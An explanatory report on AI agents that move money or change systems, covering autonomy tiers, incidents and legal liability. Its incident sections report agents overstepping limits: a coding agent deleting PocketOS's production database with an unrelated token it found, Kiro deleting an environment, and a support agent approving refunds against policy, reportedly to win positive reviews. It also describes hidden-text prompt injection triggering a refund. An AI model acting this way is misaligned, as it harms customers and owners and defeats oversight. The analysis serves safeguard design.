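# AI agents that issue refunds, restart services, trade and deploy code: consequences and safeguards

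## What an operational agent is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling software tools until it completes a task. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, and distinguishes them from applications that include a language model but don't let it control the workflow. Some agents only read and report, while others issue refunds, restart servers, place trades or put new code into production. This second group are operational agents, whose tool calls move money or change services, data or commitments outside the conversation.

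Tools that let agents act have spread quickly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein divided them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, as measured by downloads, which do not show how often agents called the tools. Many action tools also do only minor things, such as editing a file. The shift towards action tools is still clear, and Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

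### How an agent pays a refund

Suppose a customer tells a shop that the kettle in order 118 arrived cracked and asks for a £40 refund. The shop's agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that passes information to the model, runs its tool calls and applies rules to them. The harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs.

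The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness then runs the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Here the model might first request the details of order 118. The harness looks up the order and sends the result back to the model, which then requests a refund of 40 pounds for that order. The harness runs that request too and reports the outcome. The loop ends when the model replies to the customer without making another tool call.

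The harness needs a credential to reach the payment system. This is usually an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do. According to *Restricted API keys*, by the payment company Stripe, anyone holding an ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, including reading customer data and triggering payouts. A restricted key has a separate setting (none, read or write) for each kind of resource. If the shop's key can write refunds but has no access to payouts, the agent cannot trigger a payout, whatever the model outputs.

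The last step happens inside the payment system. An account owner can tag a key as belonging to an agent. By default, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, when the harness submits the refund with such a key, Stripe returns an error and opens an approval request. If a designated reviewer approves, the refund completes automatically. If the reviewer denies it, the refund is not made, and an unanswered request expires after 14 days. The owner can limit the rule to refunds above some amount, or delete it, in which case the 40 pounds leave the account without human approval. Some of this is very recent. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gave users until the end of November 2026 to stop connecting agents with full-access secret keys.

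### Answering, advising, drafting and acting

An operational agent that handles refunds makes the payment through its own request. This is so even if a reviewer must approve the payment first, because approval releases the agent's request and the reviewer does not have to carry out the refund. Other agents may answer questions about a shop's refund policy, advise a clerk that a customer's claim for a kettle looks valid, or draft the refund form for the clerk to submit. In each of these cases, a person still has to make the payment using their own access.

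*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates what changes when AI can act, using a hypothetical revenue department that runs three agents. One reads citizens' grievances, another drafts responses, and the third can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A citizen's scanned attachment contains hidden text that the model can read but people cannot see, with instructions to issue a refund and close the file. The first agent summarises the attachment faithfully, and the drafting agent then asks the third to pay. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the refund is about to be paid without any person having decided to pay it. If the system could only answer questions, the same hidden text would have produced a wrong answer, which an official could have ignored.

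There is a more formal definition in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents' actions as something to insure. It splits the state of the environment at time *t* into an internal part and an external part, the latter covering such things as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and production systems. An action *a* bears a side effect if it meets two conditions:

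- The probabilities for the external state at time *t* + 1 differ depending on whether the agent does *a* or does nothing.
- The agent cannot undo the change alone, freely and instantly, within time and cost limits that the contract sets.

The paper also pairs actions with safer versions that keep the same intent, such as a paper trade instead of a real one or a draft payment instead of a paid invoice. Its reversibility condition makes sense for an insurer, who has little to cover if the agent can cancel its own mistake at no cost. "Operational agent" is a broader term without that condition, because even a ten-second restart interrupts anyone using the service.

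### Four recurring examples

The refund agent moves money from a business to its customers. Each payment is usually small, but the agent may make thousands, and customers may not send the money back.

The restart agent changes whether a service is running. Microsoft's documentation for its SRE Agent, a product of this type, gives an example in which an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory at 94%, sees no recent code changes, retrieves a past incident in which a restart helped, and proposes restarting the service. An engineer approves, and memory falls to 42%. In autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service immediately, and in read-only mode it never acts. The example illustrates the sequence, but it comes from the vendor and is not evidence of how often such restarts work.

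The trading agent buys and sells, which changes what its owner holds and creates obligations to the other party in the trade. Stein's data include a tool for sending cryptocurrency through the exchange Coinbase and another for executing trades on the MetaTrader platform. Most use of the MetaTrader tool is in Cyprus.

A deployment agent replaces the code that a live service runs, so its effects reach every user of the service and continue after the agent has stopped. Programmers normally propose a change in a pull request, merge it into the main code once someone has reviewed it, and then deploy the result to production. Agents already propose many of these changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's report that each week it merges, after human review, more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests.

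Agents that issue refunds, restart services, trade and deploy code use much the same technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that most agents use a model that calls tools, and that which regulations apply to an agent depends on its domain, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect.

### Capability, autonomy and consequence

Three things can vary separately: how capable an agent's model is, how much the agent does without a person, and how much its actions matter. Discussions of agents often conflate them.

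*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do. Its framework, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, has five levels of capability (C1 to C5) and five of allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can be given. The organisation chooses a level at or below that limit, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who is accountable for them. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be able to do a task and still need approval first.

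A change to AWS's DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, shows how permission alone can make an agent operational. AWS had advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions, so it could diagnose a fault and recommend a repair but not make one. On August 25, 2026, AWS added an option that lets the agent make changes, each of which an operator must approve. The option is off by default, so the same product may now be an adviser for one customer and an operational agent for another. Takayama (2026) tested the option that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. After approval, the agent added a missing network route, but it could not restore a deleted firewall rule because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported changes.

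The consequences of an agent's actions are also separate from its autonomy. Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can raise the reader's risk considerably. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and the reach of possible harm. A single 3 puts an agent in the highest risk tier. The autonomous reader and the wire-transfer assistant would probably both be in that tier, the reader for its autonomy and the assistant for its irreversible payments. The rule is cautious, but putting both agents in one tier hides the difference between them that matters most for choosing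 safeguards.

### Published tiers

Neither "operational agent" nor "operational tier" is a standard term. Hsu and colleagues, whose paper is a working draft from September 2026, report that finance has no shared vocabulary for what a deployed agent may do and how autonomously. They propose five tiers, adapted largely from the levels used for automated driving. Each tier specifies what the agent does and who or what takes over when it cannot continue. For a refund agent, the scale would look roughly like this:

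| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | A refund agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Not applicable: a person does the task | Suggests a refund, which a clerk pays |
| T1 | Assists with single actions that a person starts | The person | Fills in one form on request; a clerk checks and submits it |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person | Checks the order and the policy, then waits for approval |
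| T3 | Handles the whole task; requests help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handoff | Pays clear claims and passes doubtful ones to a clerk |
| T4 | Acts within fixed bounds without approval; software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Pays any refund below a cap; a person hears afterwards |

A further label, U for "unprofiled", covers deployments whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

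The tier describes a deployment, not a product. Hsu and colleagues include in the deployment the model version, the harness, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner. Two shops could run the same refund agent, one at T2 and the other at T4, so a vendor's rating cannot determine the tier. The settings cannot determine it either, because a nominal T2 deployment is in fact T3 if the approval log shows reviewers accepting everything by reflex. This seems right in principle, but it makes the tier harder to establish, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators of reflexive approval still need validation in the field.

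An agent at T0 cannot be operational. Above T0, whether an agent is operational depends on what its tools can do as well as on its tier. A research agent, for example, might work at T3 for hours and change nothing outside its own notes. Hsu and colleagues record what the tools can do separately, in twelve classes of action.

Other schemes number their levels differently, so a level number means little unless the scheme is named. Hsu and colleagues would class a refund agent that needs approval for every payment as T2, but Zheng and colleagues, whose A2 agents only give advice, would class it as A3. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose scale Zheng and colleagues summarise, rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* assigns tiers to individual actions, which run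 autonomously, run with notice to an operator, or wait for approval, so one refund agent could have actions in every tier.

### Borderline cases

A chatbot with no refund tool is not operational, even if it tells a customer that the money is on its way. Anthropic likewise says that a model can describe an action but only a tool can perform it. The promise may still cost the company money if the law holds the company to it, so the definition leaves out some systems that have external consequences. If the company gives the chatbot a tool that records the promise as a credit on the customer's account, the chatbot becomes operational, because its tool call now changes a commitment.

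An agent that opens pull requests is harder to classify. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a coding agent at T2 may open a pull request but may not merge or deploy, and a person approves every merge. On a strict reading, this agent is already slightly operational because a pull request alters a shared record, but it only drafts changes to production. Suppose instead that the repository merges every pull request that passes its tests and a pipeline deploys every merge. The agent makes the same tool call and still has no permission to deploy, but no person has to act between its request and the live service, so it is effectively a deployment agent.

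The remaining case is an agent whose faulty advice a person carries out. Suppose it blames the wrong server for a fault, and an engineer restarts that server. The agent is not operational, because the engineer used their own access to restart the server, even if they pasted in the command without reading it. Zheng and colleagues would put this agent at A2, where bad output can degrade human decisions, and they place the change from bad advice to unwanted action at A3. The outage is just as long as if the agent had restarted the server itself, but a limit on the agent's tool calls could not have prevented it, because the agent made no call to restart anything.

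## What has gone wrong when agents acted

### PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The incident is among the best-documented failures of an operational agent because PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, both published detailed accounts, though these conflict in places.

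The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane describes these steps:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not work where it tried to use them.
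2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway hosted. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives Railway instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
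5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

PocketOS noticed quickly, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

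On Sunday Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, which early coverage of Crane's widely shared first post had treated as permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, for example, had described months of data as wiped out. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with everything restored. Tom's Hardware's follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), also reported an apparently complete recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes. They were counting from when the two got in touch, so the figure leaves out most of a weekend in which PocketOS's customers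 worked without their records.

Recovery was possible because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the user had deleted them by mistake, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

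Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key, and that customers had been asking for restricted ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the widest access available, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a request can take effect, but Crane also wanted to limit what the request could do. A token confined to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But managing a live site's domains presumably requires access to production, and Abdelwahab describes no production token that can change domains but not delete volumes. The closest alternative is a separate login system for third-party apps, which has finer permissions.

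Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the answer as a confession. In it, the agent lists safety rules it had broken and admits to guessing instead of checking. The answer is not evidence of the agent's motives, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may have little to do with what produced the action. The agent also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The request, which Crane and Abdelwahab both published, is better evidence. Crane also says that the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. If so, the agent had written instructions to be careful and deleted the volume anyway, which is a reason to enforce limits outside the model.

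Fortune (2026) had reported a similar case in March, before the PocketOS incident. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the production system as duplicates to clean up. Grigorev noticed but still lost the database, which he later restored with help from AWS. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes.

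### A support agent that kept approving refunds

A refund agent can fail without any visible malfunction. One customer service agent ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to DigitalToday's summary of an early 2026 CNBC report. Suja Viswesan, a vice-president for software cybersecurity at IBM, described the case and attributed it to automated decisions interacting with unexpected situations, not to a technical defect.

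The company is unnamed, and nobody has published the number of refunds, the amount lost, how the company noticed or whether it got any money back. DigitalToday's retelling says the refunds caused the system to malfunction, although approving them was presumably the malfunction. Todd's post on a site for developers, *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, adds the unconfirmed detail that the agent continued for weeks.

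Todd's explanation is that a customer who had received a refund left a positive review, and the agent then kept approving refunds to get more positive reviews. This could happen only if information about the reviews reached the agent. The harness might have passed the reviews to the model, for instance, or the company might have used review scores to adjust the agent's instructions. Nobody has described whether or how this happened.

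DigitalToday mentions a second slow failure, at an unnamed drinks manufacturer. The company's AI system did not recognise the new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units. It is unclear whether this system was an agent built on a language model.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon had two separate sets of problems, which many accounts have treated as one. The first was in December 2025 at AWS, its cloud business. Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that this caused a 13-hour interruption.

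Amazon replied that user error, not AI, was to blame, because a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use) had been misconfigured. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently.

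In its reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The misconfigured role would explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose to delete a live environment to change it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but this does not show that an engineer would have made the same choice. It is also unclear from the accounts whether someone approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's requests for approval, and how Amazon noticed the problem. Nobody has reported any lost data. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access.

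The second set of problems affected Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see their account information or view prices for about six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported loss for that day at 6.3 million orders.

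The dispute is over what part AI played. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note described a trend of incidents and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among its features. One contributing factor it named was new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting Amazon had prepared the note for.

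Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. It said that only one incident involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The "unrelated to AI" claim is hard to accept in full, since by Amazon's own account the AI tool supplied the bad advice. But the published evidence does not contradict the narrower denial about AI-written code, because the briefing note covered several months and used the broad phrase "AI-assisted", while Amazon was speaking only about the recent outages.

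According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI, and that tool only gave advice, so no operational agent caused these outages. Extra review of changes to important systems might have helped, regardless of who or what wrote the changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems, with two reviews for each change. Amazon denies adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The report and the denial can both be true if the reset applied to all changes, whether or not they were made with AI.

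### A wallet agent's mistaken transfer

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, created Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading agent with its own wallet and X account. ITC.ua's Ukrainian-language report *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* describes how a user asked the agent for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, saying it was to treat an uncle's tetanus. That amount was then worth about $350. The agent instead sent 53 million Lobstar tokens, worth $442,000 and making up about 5% of all that existed.

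The agent could make the transfer because it controlled a wallet holding far more than any gift it was likely to make, apparently with no limit on payments. The mistake soon became public, and the agent posted that it had meant to send four dollars but had sent everything it had. As with PocketOS, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong. One X user suggested that the agent had misread data from an API and mistaken millions of tokens for thousands, but nobody has confirmed this.

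Reports of the loss range from $40,000 to $442,000, depending on how they value the tokens. The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the market price when the agent transferred them. The price rose as the story spread, and at its peak they would have been worth $442,000. But the recipient had already sold them all within about 15 minutes and received about $40,000, because there were few buyers and the sale pushed the price down. ITC.ua reports no recovery of the funds. In published advice on building agents with personality, Pash recommended avoiding guardrails. The agent went on giving away tokens, though in amounts of around $500.

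This was a faulty payment in a novelty token rather than a bad trade, but it is still useful evidence about trading agents, because they also need access to assets and must get quantities right. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, so outsiders can check its size without relying on the developer.

### A deleted television season

It is less certain that an agent caused the loss of a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. Citing anonymous sources, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edited season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the agent's job was. The raw footage survived, but the backup system failed, so Mastiff must edit the season again.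 Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from November 22 to an unspecified date in 2027.

The broadcaster, TV4, changed its explanation during the day the story broke, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first described a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. By mid-afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had traced the cause to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

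These statements do not entirely rule out an agent, because someone could still call it human error if an employee had told an agent to tidy the server and it had deleted the wrong folder. TV4 has not published its investigation, and the claim that an agent was responsible comes only from people Aftonbladet did not name. The backup failure is better established, because both sides accept that the edit could not be recovered.

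### Fast and slow failures

In the fast failures, most of the damage came from one action or a short burst of them. Grigorev saw the deletion under way and Crane responded within minutes, but noticing did not save either database. The outcome depended more on how much access the agent already had, whether deletion took effect immediately, and whether a backup existed somewhere else. Fast failures are at least easy to notice, because a website stops working or customers' records disappear.

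A slow failure consists of many actions that each look normal. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly approves 50 refunds a day at £40 each. The shop loses £2,000 a day, but no single payment looks unusual, because the customer asked for it and the agent is allowed to pay it. Customers who receive money they were not owed have little reason to complain, so the shop may find out only when someone compares total refunds with an earlier period or checks a sample against the policy. The loss depends heavily on how long that takes. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, quoted by DigitalToday, makes a similar point about small errors that build up unnoticed.

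The speed of a mistake does not determine whether it can be undone. Lobstar Wilde's transfer and the PocketOS deletion both happened quickly. Railway could restore a copy of the deleted database, but the tokens had gone to someone who sold them. In the refund example, two weeks of mistakes would leave the shop with 700 payments to recover from up to 700 customers, most of whom may have done nothing wrong, and restoring a backup would not get the money back.

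### Why a collection of incidents gives no failure rate

Several public projects collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, for example, lists the PocketOS deletion, based on press reports. Such collections show that a kind of failure can happen, and often which missing control made it worse, but not how often agents fail.

The number of reported incidents depends on three things: how many actions agents take (*N*), the probability that an action goes wrong (*p*), and the probability that a failure becomes public (*r*). Roughly,

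reported incidents = *N* × *p* × *r*.

A collection of incidents supplies only the left-hand side, the number of failures that became public. Suppose that number is 100. If agents took a million actions and every failure became public, the failure rate was 1 in 10,000. If they took a billion actions and only one failure in ten became public, it was 1 in a million. There are no good public figures for the number of actions, *N*, and even Stein's survey counted only downloads. A growing list of incidents could mean that agents are becoming less reliable, but it could equally mean that more people are using them or that journalists have become more interested.

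Some types of failure are also more likely than others to become public. A deleted database makes a good story, and its owner may publish it to get help, as Crane did. A company that has overpaid refunds for a month has good reason to keep quiet. The refund case became public only because an IBM executive mentioned it, without naming the company. Slow failures are therefore probably much more common than collections of incidents suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

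Reports of these incidents are often unreliable. A widely shared post, reprinted in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, merged Amazon's two sets of problems into one story, in which Kiro deleted a production environment and caused the six-hour retail outage. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* draws lessons about agents from the retail outages, although Amazon says no agent made the change. Leib's otherwise useful report on PocketOS wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

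Some cases are almost impossible to check. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The details are precise and plausible, but they come from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Deciding whether to count this case, or the Swedish television season, takes judgment, and a few such decisions can considerably change the total in a small collection.

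A company can measure its own agent's failure rate much more directly. It knows how many refunds the agent has paid, and its staff can check a random sample against the policy. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong.

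## Who answers for an agent's action

A court cannot order an agent to pay for its mistakes, so some person or company always bears the cost. In the PocketOS case, that could have been PocketOS itself, its suppliers (Cursor, Anthropic and Railway), the car rental businesses it served, or the drivers, outsiders who had probably never heard of PocketOS. The firm bears some losses immediately, as when a shop's agent pays refunds it should not, and can only try to pass them on. Other losses fall on customers or outsiders, who have to find someone to claim from.

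### The firm that deploys the agent

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, treats a business as responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It set out this position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on March 9, 2026. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA can impose these fines directly, according to *Free agent?*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst. The guidance explains binding law but, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, is not itself legally binding.

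The CMA gives the example of an agent that processes refund requests. The business should design it to respect customers' statutory rights, such as those for faulty goods or a change of mind, and any more generous terms in its own contracts. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers to check that its decisions reflect the reason for each request, the time limits and the amounts due. If the agent sometimes ignores an extended returns policy, the business should quickly refine its prompts or workflows, though the PocketOS deletion showed that better prompts may not be enough.

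The example is about customers who receive less than the business owes them. An agent that pays too much, like the one Viswesan described, may break no consumer law, and its owner loses the money. The comparison with an employee also works better for customers than for the firm. An employer can discipline a careless clerk, and occasionally sue one, but a firm whose agent overpays can seek compensation only from its supplier or an insurer.

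### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

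Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's reading of the argument, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over its accuracy, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

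Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, an established ground that requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a note on the case, the lawyer Sookman (2024) called the decision an incremental development. It is also a weak precedent, because other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without supplying a copy of them. The chatbot only gave information, so it was not an operational agent. Still, a company that is responsible for the information its software gives would find it hard to deny responsibility for a payment the same software made.

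The case remains the standard reference. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) cites no other ruling, though courts may have decided similar cases with less publicity. Its next example did not go to court. In April 2025, Cursor's support bot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and a co-founder publicly corrected it.

### A refund promised beyond policy

Suppose a shop accepts unwanted goods for 30 days, but its agent promises a £40 refund to a customer who asks to return an unwanted kettle on day 45. The shop never allowed this, so the agent had no actual authority. But the promise may still bind the shop under apparent authority, which applies when a customer reasonably believes that a representative has permission and the belief comes from the business's own conduct. Here the shop put the agent on its website, under its own name, to deal with refunds. The customer's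 belief would be much less reasonable if the agent had promised £4,000, if a notice in the chat window reserved late refunds for staff, or if the customer had tricked the agent into agreeing.

Courts developed this doctrine for human representatives, and American lawyers disagree about whether it extends to software. The disagreement may not matter much, because a court can treat the agent's message as the shop's own statement, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's website. The customer's bigger problem is that English law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and this customer gave nothing. A customer who dropped a genuine complaint in exchange for the refund would have a better claim.

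According to a legal commentary republished by Mondaq, an agent's lack of authority does not by itself settle liability, because a message that fails to change a contract can still mislead someone who relies on it. The commentary describes a disclaimer as only one fact among several, which counts for less when the agent operates inside a customer's account and answers without qualification.

### Taking back a refund already paid

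Once the agent has paid the £40, the shop has to make a claim to get it back. English law generally allows people to recover money they paid by mistake, even a careless one, unless the recipient has in good faith changed their position because of the payment. If the agent paid the same refund twice, or sent £400 instead of £40, the shop should have a good case. If the agent waived the 30-day limit, the customer can reply that the shop, through its agent, decided to pay. The shop would probably find that harder to answer, although it is uncertain how a court would treat a decision that no person made.

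A US rule makes a similar distinction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* explains when reversing a direct deposit does not count as an unauthorised withdrawal. It lists deposits to the wrong account, duplicate deposits and deposits of the wrong amount. It does not list payments that break company policy but send the intended amount to the intended customer.

After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading software sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this breached its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority examined what B2C2's programmer knew, because the software followed fixed rules the programmer had written. That approach works poorly for a language model, because nobody writes the rule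 behind any particular trade.

A legal right to the money may also be worth little in practice, because pursuing a customer for £40 could easily cost more than it recovered.

### Agents that customers send into their own accounts

Customers also use their own agents, and sometimes give them the username and password for a bank account. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit what a consumer can lose through unauthorised transfers. For debit cards, the limit is typically up to $500 if the consumer gives adequate notice, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit.

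An important exception covers anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, such as, in the CFPB's example, a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. So if a customer gives an agent their password and asks it to send a friend $200, and it sends $2,000, the bank will probably owe the customer nothing.

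A law firm's alert on agents' payments, also on Mondaq, calls this question between customer and bank "largely settled". That seems right for an agent that merely oversteps its instructions, but other cases are less clear:

- **Software as a "person".** Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank would presumably argue that the customer gave access to the company running the agent, which is harder to say of an agent running on the customer's own computer.
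- **Stolen credentials.** The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster hacked a company with which the consumer had shared account details. The consumer's own carelessness does not increase their liability.
- **Hidden instructions.** Suppose text on a web page induces the agent to pay a fraudster. The fraudster caused the payment but never held the password, and the agent that held it had the customer's permission to use it. Neither CFPB document addresses this.

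Credit card and business payments follow different rules. According to the Mondaq alert, a credit card purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had even apparent authority, but cardholders can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears that loss. For business payments, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure, and a payment that passes it generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company that gives a trading agent its bank credentials therefore has less protection than a consumer.

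### What the banks' warnings change

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refused to let outside AI agents log in with customers' credentials, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo instead wrote new terms, effective November 24, under which customers use agents at their own risk and authorise everything the agents do. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said of such agents, "There's a liability transfer," as quoted in More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

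The new terms shift little liability when an agent oversteps its instructions, because Regulation E already left that loss with the customer. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated transactions by a customer's human delegates as authorised, including unwanted ones, except where the law forbids it. The new terms treat software in much the same way. The blocking is a bigger practical change because it stops agents from moving money at all, although the three banks still allow some read-only access to account data.

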